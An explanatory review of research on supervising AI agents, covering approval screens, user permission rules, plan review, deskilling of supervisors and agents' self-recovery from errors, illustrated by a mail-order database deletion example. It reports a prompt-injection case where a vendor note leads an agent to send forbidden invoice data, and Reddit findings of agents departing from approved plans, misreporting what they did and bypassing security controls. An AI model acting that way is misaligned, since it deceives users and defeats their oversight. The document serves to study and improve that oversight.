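People can still catch things that software doesn't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with several AI agents. The human caught 12 percent of the sub-agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. Those shares are low, but the agents mostly found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. This may be why the human was useful there, while the testers in Anthropic's trial, who had only the text of a command and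 no special knowledge of what it would affect, added so little. A dispatch clerk who knows that a father and son live at the same address could also use that knowledge to catch a mistake, if shown the list.

Some evidence suggests that the most serious failures are also the hardest to notice. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted the failures they described into 23 types. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples. The more serious users considered a type of failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Users rated bypassed security controls and exposed private information as the most serious failures.

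These are users' opinions about whether they would notice a failure, and nobody measured whether they would have. People can also report only the failures they spotted or learned about later, and they forget some of those. When asked for a failure they had experienced, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the researchers' definition, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. When the researchers showed them examples, at least one person recognised each type from experience. A user's claim that their agent has never made a certain kind of mistake is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

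### What the person sees

If people often don't know what to look for, better screens should help, and there is some evidence that they do.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses as its main example a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. Nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the data the user said not to send.

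The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and had each make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
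| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence put together in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen shows the person that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the attachment would go to the auditor if sent. It doesn't show whether this breaks the rule, but the rule is on the same screen.

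Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from putting the consequence into one statement is less certain. After adjustment, the statement reduced approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of nearly 20 points to an increase of almost 4. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did no better with the statement than with the log, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests with each. Software must also identify the consequence before it can display it. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to do this detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, so some harmful requests would reach the person without the consequence stated.

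Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers refused 45 percent of harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. This is probably in part because half the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them reason to keep looking. They also made 12 decisions rather than dozens. An employee whose agent goes wrong once in a thousand runs is much more like the testers, so the four rates are better evidence about which screen to choose than about how well people will do with it at work.

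### Asking, refusing and setting rules

Software can screen an agent's actions and still leave the decision to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, which took them about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

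People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. People in this group still blocked only 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions. In Anthropic's trial, the reviewer refused dangerous commands without asking a person. If a similar reviewer had only asked, the 937 commands it correctly flagged would have gone to people who approve most of what they see.

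The 59.6 percent figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 13.6 percent, because Yan's participants were judging overreach, which is a different problem and one that users sometimes welcome. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many real users would appreciate that call. The plain descriptions may also have helped participants, since an action like buying a lounge pass is easy to understand.

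Yan's remaining group wrote its own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". This is roughly what the first view recommends, with the principal setting limits before the agent starts. But the group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach, less than either of the others. Yan recruited some of its members later, so the assignment wasn't fully random, but the records show why the rules didn't block more. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times in three. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

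So the result is evidence against limits that rely on the user to answer a question when they are busiest, but it has little bearing on withholding the delete function from the agent, since that requires no action from anyone.

### Plans and summaries

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, but an older experiment is a reason to be cautious about relying on plan review. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, including payments and flight bookings. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could step in while the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

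Three of the six plans had flaws but looked plausible, and most people trusted them. On each of those tasks, no more than 27 percent of any group judged correctly whether to rely on the plan. People's edits slightly improved one flawed plan and made all three good plans worse. Intervening while the agent carried out the plan helped more on one task, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could intervene got the right result at least 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent or less for those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, though, neither editing nor intervening reliably improved the results.

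Agents have improved a lot since then, and the participants worked on the researchers' tasks rather than their own. People who review a plan for their own project know what they want, so they may notice that the agent misunderstood their goal even if they miss a technical flaw.

Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 instances of failure on Reddit. In 11.5 percent of them, the agent departed from the expected course, sometimes right after the user had approved a plan. In another 10.3 percent, the agent misreported what it had done, so users could not rely on its final summary to catch mistakes.

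The layout of the summary may affect how well people catch mistakes in a finished run. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a flowchart of the agent's steps with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart and 65 percent with the list, although they took longer with the list and the tasks differed between the two. A reader can dispute a specific assumption such as "the family does not live in Washington State."

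The third study tested a polished version of the list, linked to the agent's full record. Participants who recognised a wrong answer did so in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect this was because of the rows of green ticks beside requirements that the agent had wrongly marked as met. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives builders reason to be wary of judging a display by whether users feel better informed.

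The designs that did best in these studies gave people something to compare the action with, such as their own instruction or a stated assumption. At the mail-order company, a useful screen would repeat the employee's words, "remove the duplicate customer records", above a sentence like "This permanently deletes 1,140 records, including 60 for customers with recent orders." The employee would need no database skills to object. But the builder or deployer has to think of comparing the list with recent orders, and software that can do that could also block the deletion without asking.

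### What the check is worth now

The earlier calculation of whether a check is worthwhile assumed that the supervisor would catch 80 percent of serious errors. At the testers' measured rate of 13.6 percent, the check is worth 0.001 × 0.136 × 0.9 × $50,000, or about $6 per clean-up. It costs $10, so the company should drop it or improve it. The supervisor would have to catch 22 percent of serious errors for the check to break even, which is more than the testers caught even when they were fresh. After 50 prompts, the testers' rate fell to 5 percent, at which the check is worth $2.25.

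People rarely get just one prompt, so charging $10 for a click, which was the price of reading a whole deletion list, is less unfair than it may seem. If each prompt takes 16 seconds, the median for the plainest screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, 50 prompts take about 13 minutes, or about $7 of the time of someone who earns $30 an hour, and by the end that person is catching very little.

The case for adding a person after an automated reviewer looks even weaker. The last section assumed that a supervisor would notice the errors the reviewer missed as reliably as any others, which made a second check worth $61 when an error would cost $500,000. In Anthropic's trial, the person added only 6 catches in 1,053. At that rate, the second check is worth about 26 cents for a $50,000 error and $2.56 for a $500,000 one. Since the check costs $10, an error would have to cost nearly $2 million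 to justify it.

These calculations apply to a person who clicks through a stream of prompts. They are a reason to stop relying on that arrangement for permanent deletions, but they don't show that careful review is worthless. A supervisor who sees one list a week, with the consequences spelled out, might come closer to the 76 percent that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers reached with the best screen. At that rate, the check would be worth $34. That is probably too hopeful when real errors are so rare, but even half that rate, up from 13.6 percent, would more than pay for the check. Sending the supervisor more prompts would lower the rate.

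*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) develops this last point with a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, a guard program that sends a person 500 actions a day leads to a worse outcome than one that sends five, and it is safest to send only some of the actions for review. These results come from calculations on scored actions, with no human reviewers, but the testers' fall from 17 to 5 percent is the kind of decline the model assumes. A deployer who adds a prompt for a minor action uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a major one later in the day.

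### How many agents one person can watch

The same limit applies when one person runs several agents at once. Robotics researchers have a rough estimate, called fan-out, of how many agents one person can manage. It divides the time an agent can work unattended by the time it then needs from the person, and adds one. If each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the estimate is 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or 6, because the person can attend to five other agents while the first one works.

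One person can supervise at most six agents, because six agents at 4 minutes each fill the entire 24-minute cycle. That leaves no slack, but agents don't finish at evenly spaced times, and people need time to remember what each one was doing. When an agent goes wrong, it needs far more than 4 minutes, and the other five must wait or carry on unsupervised.

The estimate can also make poor supervision look efficient. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Those times cover the whole task, so they only illustrate the point. If they were the attention each agent needs after 20 minutes of work, a person who misses defects could run four agents, while a person who finds them could run fewer than three. A manager who set workloads by timing the staff would then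 give the most agents to those who check least.

The unattended time varies widely too. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic, while about one turn in a thousand ran for more than 40 minutes. If an agent works for 45 seconds and a person needs 33 seconds to make a considered decision, fan-out is a little over two agents per person. Longer runs let one person supervise more agents in theory, but they also give each agent more time to do damage before anyone looks. The mail-order agent took twenty minutes to do its task, so someone supervising six agents at that pace would not have looked at it until after the records were gone.

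## Whether supervisors keep the skill to take over

At the mail-order company, a dispatch clerk needs no technical knowledge to notice the missing records, because the printer produces labels without addresses. Restoring the records is harder, because someone has to compare the live table with an earlier backup, find the sixty real customers among 1,140 deleted records and put them back without overwriting that morning's changes. The database administrator did this kind of work every month when the company still removed duplicates by hand. After two years of leaving it to the agent, the administrator may be out of practice, and a new one may never have learned how to do it.

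Some recovery steps need little skill. Anyone with the right access can hold the billing run and revoke the agent's password. Lost practice matters most when supervisors have to diagnose the problem and repair the damage.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of how automation makes people worse at supervising it. It starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators still do whatever the designer couldn't automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

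Supervisors' skill fades when they only watch. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this hands-on experience.

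Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when lack of practice has left them with less. The first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on what they learned as manual operators, but their successors lack that experience. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

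This argument is based on earlier research, not a new experiment. What it says about knowledge applies to AI agents more directly than what it says about physical skill, because restoring a database doesn't require physical skill.

### Out of the loop

A supervisor who keeps every skill can still be slow to take over because they don't know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time. Researchers call this difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem, and they call the missing knowledge situation awareness.

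Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how well people take over when automation fails, using a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. After the program failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people went from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

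The experiment concerns what people lose while a machine is doing the task. Skills that fade over years are a different problem and need a different remedy. A clear log of the agent's twenty minutes of work would help the database administrator catch up, but not relearn a forgotten method of restoring records.

### Doctors who grew used to AI

In late 2021 four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The clinics switched it on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000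 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The software may not have caused all of the decline. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways.

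A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the rates below can be compared within each country but not between the two.

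| Doctors | Before the software | Unaided, while using it on other days | With the software on | After they stopped using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | Not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | Not measured | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | Not measured | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies measured unaided work at different times. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. In that case, the Polish doctors had probably become less watchful but could still recognise an adenoma. However, the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss, and its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent.

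Even with the software on, doctors in the Polish study found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. The software may have only partly made up for the skill they had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill only in the Polish study. The skill in question was spotting growths, which is a form of noticing. The doctors kept handling the instrument themselves throughout, so neither study shows what happens to a skill that people have handed over completely.

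### Programmers who let AI write the code

Repair skills are easier to study in programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. Both had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code, but only one group had an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a single short session. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

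The groups differed most on debugging questions, which asked them to find and explain faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Solving errors alone is also close to what a supervisor must do when an agent fails.

Some people learned well with AI. Seven participants who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65 percent on the quiz, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks and measured how well people learned something new, so it can't show whether experts forget what they already know.

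*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) comes closer to a real takeover. Participants built a web program with either a coding agent or a chatbot that left them to write the code themselves. They then answered questions about their code and extended it without the agent. Agent users did better on the first task but understood their code much less. They did slightly better than chatbot users on the extension, but worse once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version. That adjustment may be unfair to the agent users, because someone who writes accurate code with only a chatbot is probably a stronger programmer than someone who gets equally accurate code from an agent. In the unadjusted results, poorer understanding didn't stop the agent users from extending their code, at least for a small program.

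Other results are mixed too. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with a code generator did as well without it as those who had trained by hand, and the groups still didn't differ significantly a week later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Skill tended to grow more slowly among users whose records suggested that AI was replacing practice, except among those on the rosters for two major contests that forbid AI. Those competitors may have used AI differently because they knew they would have to perform without it. But the contests also select for people who have kept learning, so the comparison can't show that an AI-free test protects skill.

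For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. But they found its code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Mitchell and colleagues quote the study's description of developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which makes even simple faults hard to find and fix.

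The volume of code adds to this distance. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a programmer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. In the survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their code. Interviews and surveys like these suggest that a skilled programmer can become unfamiliar with a particular program, but they can't measure how much ability people have lost.

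### Whether better agents make oversight worse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. As an agent improves, it makes fewer errors, its supervisor gets less practice at repairing them, and the errors that remain may be harder to repair.

Suppose the mail-order company's first agent deletes active customers' records in one clean-up in a hundred. At twenty clean-ups a month, that happens about every five months, and the administrator fully repairs nine cases in ten. A better agent makes the same mistake once in a thousand clean-ups, or about every four years, and the administrator, now out of practice, can repair only half the cases. Over 10,000 clean-ups, the first agent leaves ten errors unrepaired and the better one leaves five, so customers are better off even though the administrator has become much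 worse at repairs. If the administrator could no longer repair any errors, the better agent would leave ten, the same number as the first.

Supervisors could also get worse at repairing an agent's mistakes because the mistakes become harder, even if the supervisors lose no skill. Improvements to the agent may remove the obvious failures first, such as a run that empties the whole table, and leave subtle ones, such as a few merged families that nobody notices for months. An administrator in regular practice would struggle with those too. To separate the effect of harder mistakes from the effect of lost skill, researchers would have to give the same failures to people in practice and people out of practice.

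The company might also trust the better agent with more. If each unrepaired error then costs $500,000 instead of $50,000, the average loss per clean-up is $250, up from $50 with the first agent. A better agent can easily make its supervisor less able to step in, but total harm rises only if the remaining errors are costly enough to outweigh the drop in their number. The deployer has some control over this because it decides what to entrust to the agent.

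There isn't yet enough evidence to say how quickly repair skills fade in practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while usage data cover far more people but don't show what they learned.

### Leaving the repair to specialists

The mail-order company could pay a database specialist to restore its records, just as most drivers rely on a mechanic to repair a gearbox. This would also ease the shortage of practice, because the company has a serious deletion about once every four years, while a specialist who served 200 such companies would handle nearly one a week.

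People may also need different skills from the ones they are losing. Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, summarise two round-table discussions in which researchers and practitioners expected the checking of software to matter more as agents write more of it. It is unclear which of the old skills this requires. The survey in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggests that programmers do less decomposition (breaking a problem into parts) when they work with AI. The paper leaves open whether people need that skill to direct an agent well.

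An outside specialist has to arrive in time, though, and then learn how the company's billing and dispatch use the customer table. That delay may be acceptable when the problem is late parcels. For failures that unfold in seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Another AI agent could make the repair faster than a specialist, but someone still has to judge whether the repair is right. If the second agent also assumes that records with the same name and address belong to one person, it will restore the wrong records.

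Many specialists learn by doing routine work, which companies are most likely to give to agents. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a developer recalls submitting mostly AI-written code in the first month of a job and being unable to explain its structure to reviewers. If many beginners start this way, in ten years companies could have fewer specialists to call on. One company can sensibly give up a skill that others keep, but this stops working if they all give it up.

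### Practice, rotation, pauses and drills

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or to give them a simulator if that was impractical. Some operators apparently wanted the practice. At one automated plant, managers had to be there at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. The mail-order company could have its administrator do one clean-up in ten without the agent. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* similarly proposes that doctors handle occasional cases without AI, to measure their unaided skill.

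The Polish study is a reason not to expect too much from regular unaided work. After the software arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the software caused the fall, working unaided that often didn't prevent it. The same doubt applies to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to rotate people between assisted and unassisted work. Unaided work might still preserve a repair skill that would otherwise go unused, but the colonoscopy studies didn't test that.

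A break restores a supervisor's attention, which helps with approval fatigue but doesn't teach them how to repair a database. A pause in which they have to explain what the agent did might teach them. Weak evidence for this comes from the programmers who asked Shen and Tamkin's assistant about concepts. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues for building this kind of learning into coding agents. But the explanations could become a formality. Bainbridge observed that operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

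The evidence is better for AI that guides people while they do the work themselves. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching kidney wounds with a robot while software showed them the path an expert's instrument would take. They still did better than a control group when tested without the guidance. But they made every stitch themselves, whereas people use an AI agent to avoid doing the work. Endsley and Kiris found that people stay more aware when they keep more control, but leaving people more control would likewise save the company less labour than it hoped.

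Drills on staged failures are the closest practice for taking over. The supervisor knows something is wrong and has to fix it, whereas planted errors test whether the supervisor is paying attention. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. A drill on a copy of the customer table avoids that problem. It can't prepare the administrator for a failure nobody has imagined, which is why Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Endsley and Kiris studied how people cope when automation fails, but their study doesn't show that rehearsing failures helps people cope better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular retraining among other measures, and call for researchers to evaluate these measures with people who supervise AI agents.

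A drill could be worthwhile even if it helped only slightly. If the administrator spends four hours each quarter restoring deleted customers on a copy, at $50 an hour, the drill costs $200. With one $50,000 error per thousand clean-ups and no other checks, the company expects to lose $3,000 a quarter, so the drill pays for itself if it reduces that loss by 7 percent. If the agent can only archive records, the expected loss is $30 a quarter, so the drill would cost more than it could save.

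## Whether agents correct their own mistakes

If AI agents repaired their own mistakes, it would matter less that their supervisors were out of practice. ReInBench, a dataset published by Duan and colleagues in October 2026, covers 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of these errors without outside help, which is known as self-recovery.

### Counting errors and repairs

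The runs came from two existing collections. In one, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 did desktop tasks such as editing spreadsheets or moving data between programs. In the other, an agent built on GPT-5 used websites. All four models were released before mid-2026.

Two newer language models searched each run for errors separately, and three researchers checked every label. Where the two models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. They marked where each error began, where the agent showed that it had noticed, and where the error was gone. They specified what evidence the record had to contain for an error to count as repaired, so an agent's claim to have fixed it was not enough. In 172 cases, the agent repaired an error without any clear sign of having noticed it. For example, an agent might switch back and forth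 between two product pages for no reason and then pick the right product.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Share the agent repaired | Unrepaired errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 and repaired a larger share of them, so it left a third as many unrepaired. On the tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4 percent of its errors and Claude 3.7 repaired 43.8 percent.

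Agents repaired 54.8 percent of errors across all desktop tasks and 32.8 percent on the web. The web agent used a different model and different software, and its records had no screenshots, which left the researchers less evidence to confirm a repair. The gap therefore doesn't show that errors are harder to repair on websites.

The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Agents that noticed an error usually did so within about a step, but the time they needed to fix it varied much more.

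Agents that had repaired one error in a run repaired 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5 percent of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. The difference could also arise because the types of error an agent has already fixed are easier to fix.

### Repairing an error and finishing the task

An agent can repair an error and still fail the task. In the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task 60.0 percent of the time when they repaired every error, 18.0 percent when they repaired some, and 20.6 percent when they repaired none.

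A task usually has several requirements, and a single unrepaired error can break one of them. If the mail-order agent had noticed that it was reading an old copy of the customer table and switched to the live one, it would have repaired a real error and still deleted sixty customers. Even so, the figures aren't enough to conclude that repairing some errors is no better than repairing none. A run can only be partly repaired if it contains at least two errors, so those runs probably included harder tasks. A run with no repairs may contain a single error that didn't matter. Easy tasks could also raise both the repair rate and the completion rate, so they may account for part of the 60 percent.

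### Errors that raise no alarm

Two other studies tested newer models on errors that are harder to notice, and found much lower recovery rates.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used long tasks that averaged more than 60 steps and often involved several applications. They found the decisive error in each of 619 failed runs and restarted the agent at various points up to 25 steps after the error. GPT 5.5 noticed the error in 38 percent of its restarts and went on to complete the task in 22 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed it in 33 percent and completed the task in 24 percent.

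When agents restarted immediately after the error, most of the successful recoveries were from visible slips, such as a wrong click. No agent recovered from a planning error without a hint, because a bad plan doesn't make anything on the screen look wrong. None of the six models recovered when restarted 25 steps after the error, when the screenshot showing it was no longer among the 20 the agent could see. Most of the restarts involved much weaker models than GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, so this last result is weaker evidence about the best models.

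These rates are low partly because Hu and colleagues started from failed runs. GPT 5.5 completed 85 percent of the tasks when it began from scratch, and the results leave out any errors it repaired in those runs. Duan and colleagues counted errors in both successful and failed runs, so their figures are a better guide to how often agents repair errors in general. Hu and colleagues' figures describe the errors that somebody else will probably have to catch.

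Builders may be able to help agents recover from mistakes more often by training them on examples of recovery. Hu and colleagues raised a small model's recovery rate from 0.35 percent to 10.3 percent this way, while training it on more examples of successful work left the rate unchanged.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied errors that agents make when using tools. In one case, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message that the change had succeeded. The researchers collected 129 agent errors and had twelve models continue from just after each one, with four levels of help. They tested the most capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, on 75 of the errors.

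| Help the agent received | GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely | All models corrected the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% |
| The location of the wrong action | 27% | 16% | 2% |
| An explanation and a repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% |

For a complete recovery, the agent also had to finish the task, leave other data intact and tell the user, if there was one, about the error. The rates include 15 errors that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which the researchers found no fix. Most of the errors came from a different model's run. But even on errors with a known fix, the best model recovered completely only 54 percent of the time with a plan.

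In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, agents successfully finished the task in 84 runs but left the original error in place in 40 of them. Some of these runs left a duplicate payment. The researchers tested only models with public weights in AppWorld.

The mail-order agent's deletion also triggered no warning, whereas an agent at least gets a signal that something is wrong when an automated reviewer refuses its action.

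### Predicting which errors will last

When an agent makes an error, a supervisor would like to know whether the agent will fix it. Duan and colleagues built a program called ReCoF to predict this from the goal and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. One part compares this information with patterns from past runs, another gets a prediction from a language model, and a final part sets how much weight each result receives.

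In a test on 238 desktop errors, ReCoF missed 25.3 percent of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never repaired, 35.6 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 41.1 percent for Kimi K2.5. A language model working alone missed between 43 and 56 percent. About three in ten of the errors ReCoF flagged were ones the agent would have repaired anyway.

The test gave ReCoF the location of each error, which made the task easier. In practice, a person or another program would have to detect the error first. Duan and colleagues also didn't test whether stepping in after a prediction improved the outcome.

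### When to step in

Interrupting an agent has a cost, and so does waiting for a repair that never comes. Let q be the chance that the agent repairs the error itself, W the extra loss if the supervisor waits in vain, and I the cost of interrupting. Waiting costs W with probability 1 − q, so the supervisor should step in when

(1 − q) × W > I

The agent's chance of repairing the average desktop error, q, is 0.548. If waiting in vain wastes 10 minutes and interrupting takes 3, the expected loss from waiting is 0.452 × 10, or about 4.5 minutes, so the supervisor should step in. With these times, waiting is better only if the agent has more than a 70 percent chance of repairing the error.

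| Situation | q | W in minutes | Expected loss from waiting | If interrupting costs 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average desktop error | 0.548 | 10 | 4.5 | Step in |
| Error by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.659 | 10 | 3.4 | Step in, but only just |
| Error of a type the agent has already repaired in this run | 0.76 | 10 | 2.4 | Wait |
| Average error, still there after two steps | 0.38 at most | 10 | 6.2 or more | Step in |
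| Average error, just before a permanent deletion | 0.548 | 600 | 271 | Step in |

The fourth row follows from the median. At least half of the repairs that agents eventually make on desktop tasks happen within two steps, so the agent is less likely to fix an error that lasts longer. If a short wait does almost no harm, a supervisor can give the agent two or three steps to fix an error before intervening. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a similar adjustment, in which the software waits for three identical tool calls in a row instead of two before intervening again.

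A prediction like ReCoF's can help when W is small. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 makes 100 errors and would leave 34 unrepaired. ReCoF would flag about 22 of those 34, along with 8 errors that the agent would have repaired itself. If each interruption takes 3 minutes and each unrepaired error wastes 10, the 30 interruptions take 90 minutes and the 12 missed errors waste 120, for a total of 210. Interrupting every time would take 300 minutes, and always waiting would waste 340.

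The last row of the table applies to the mail-order agent after it has put the father and son in one group but before it deletes anything. If repairing the deletion would take ten hours, the supervisor should interrupt unless the agent is at least 99.5 percent likely to correct itself. ReCoF isn't nearly accurate enough for this, because repairing twelve missed errors at ten hours each would take far longer than interrupting all hundred times.

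The rule no longer helps after the deletion, because the agent can't undo the deletion and interrupting won't save the ten hours. The supervisor has to step in beforehand. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs state by state, and in nine of them they could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible. In all nine, that moment was the wrong action itself.

An agent that paused before every irreversible action might not pause often. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, which would mean about four pauses in a run of 500 actions. But Claude classified each action in isolation, and an agent that mistakes a live table for a marketing list may not pause when it should.

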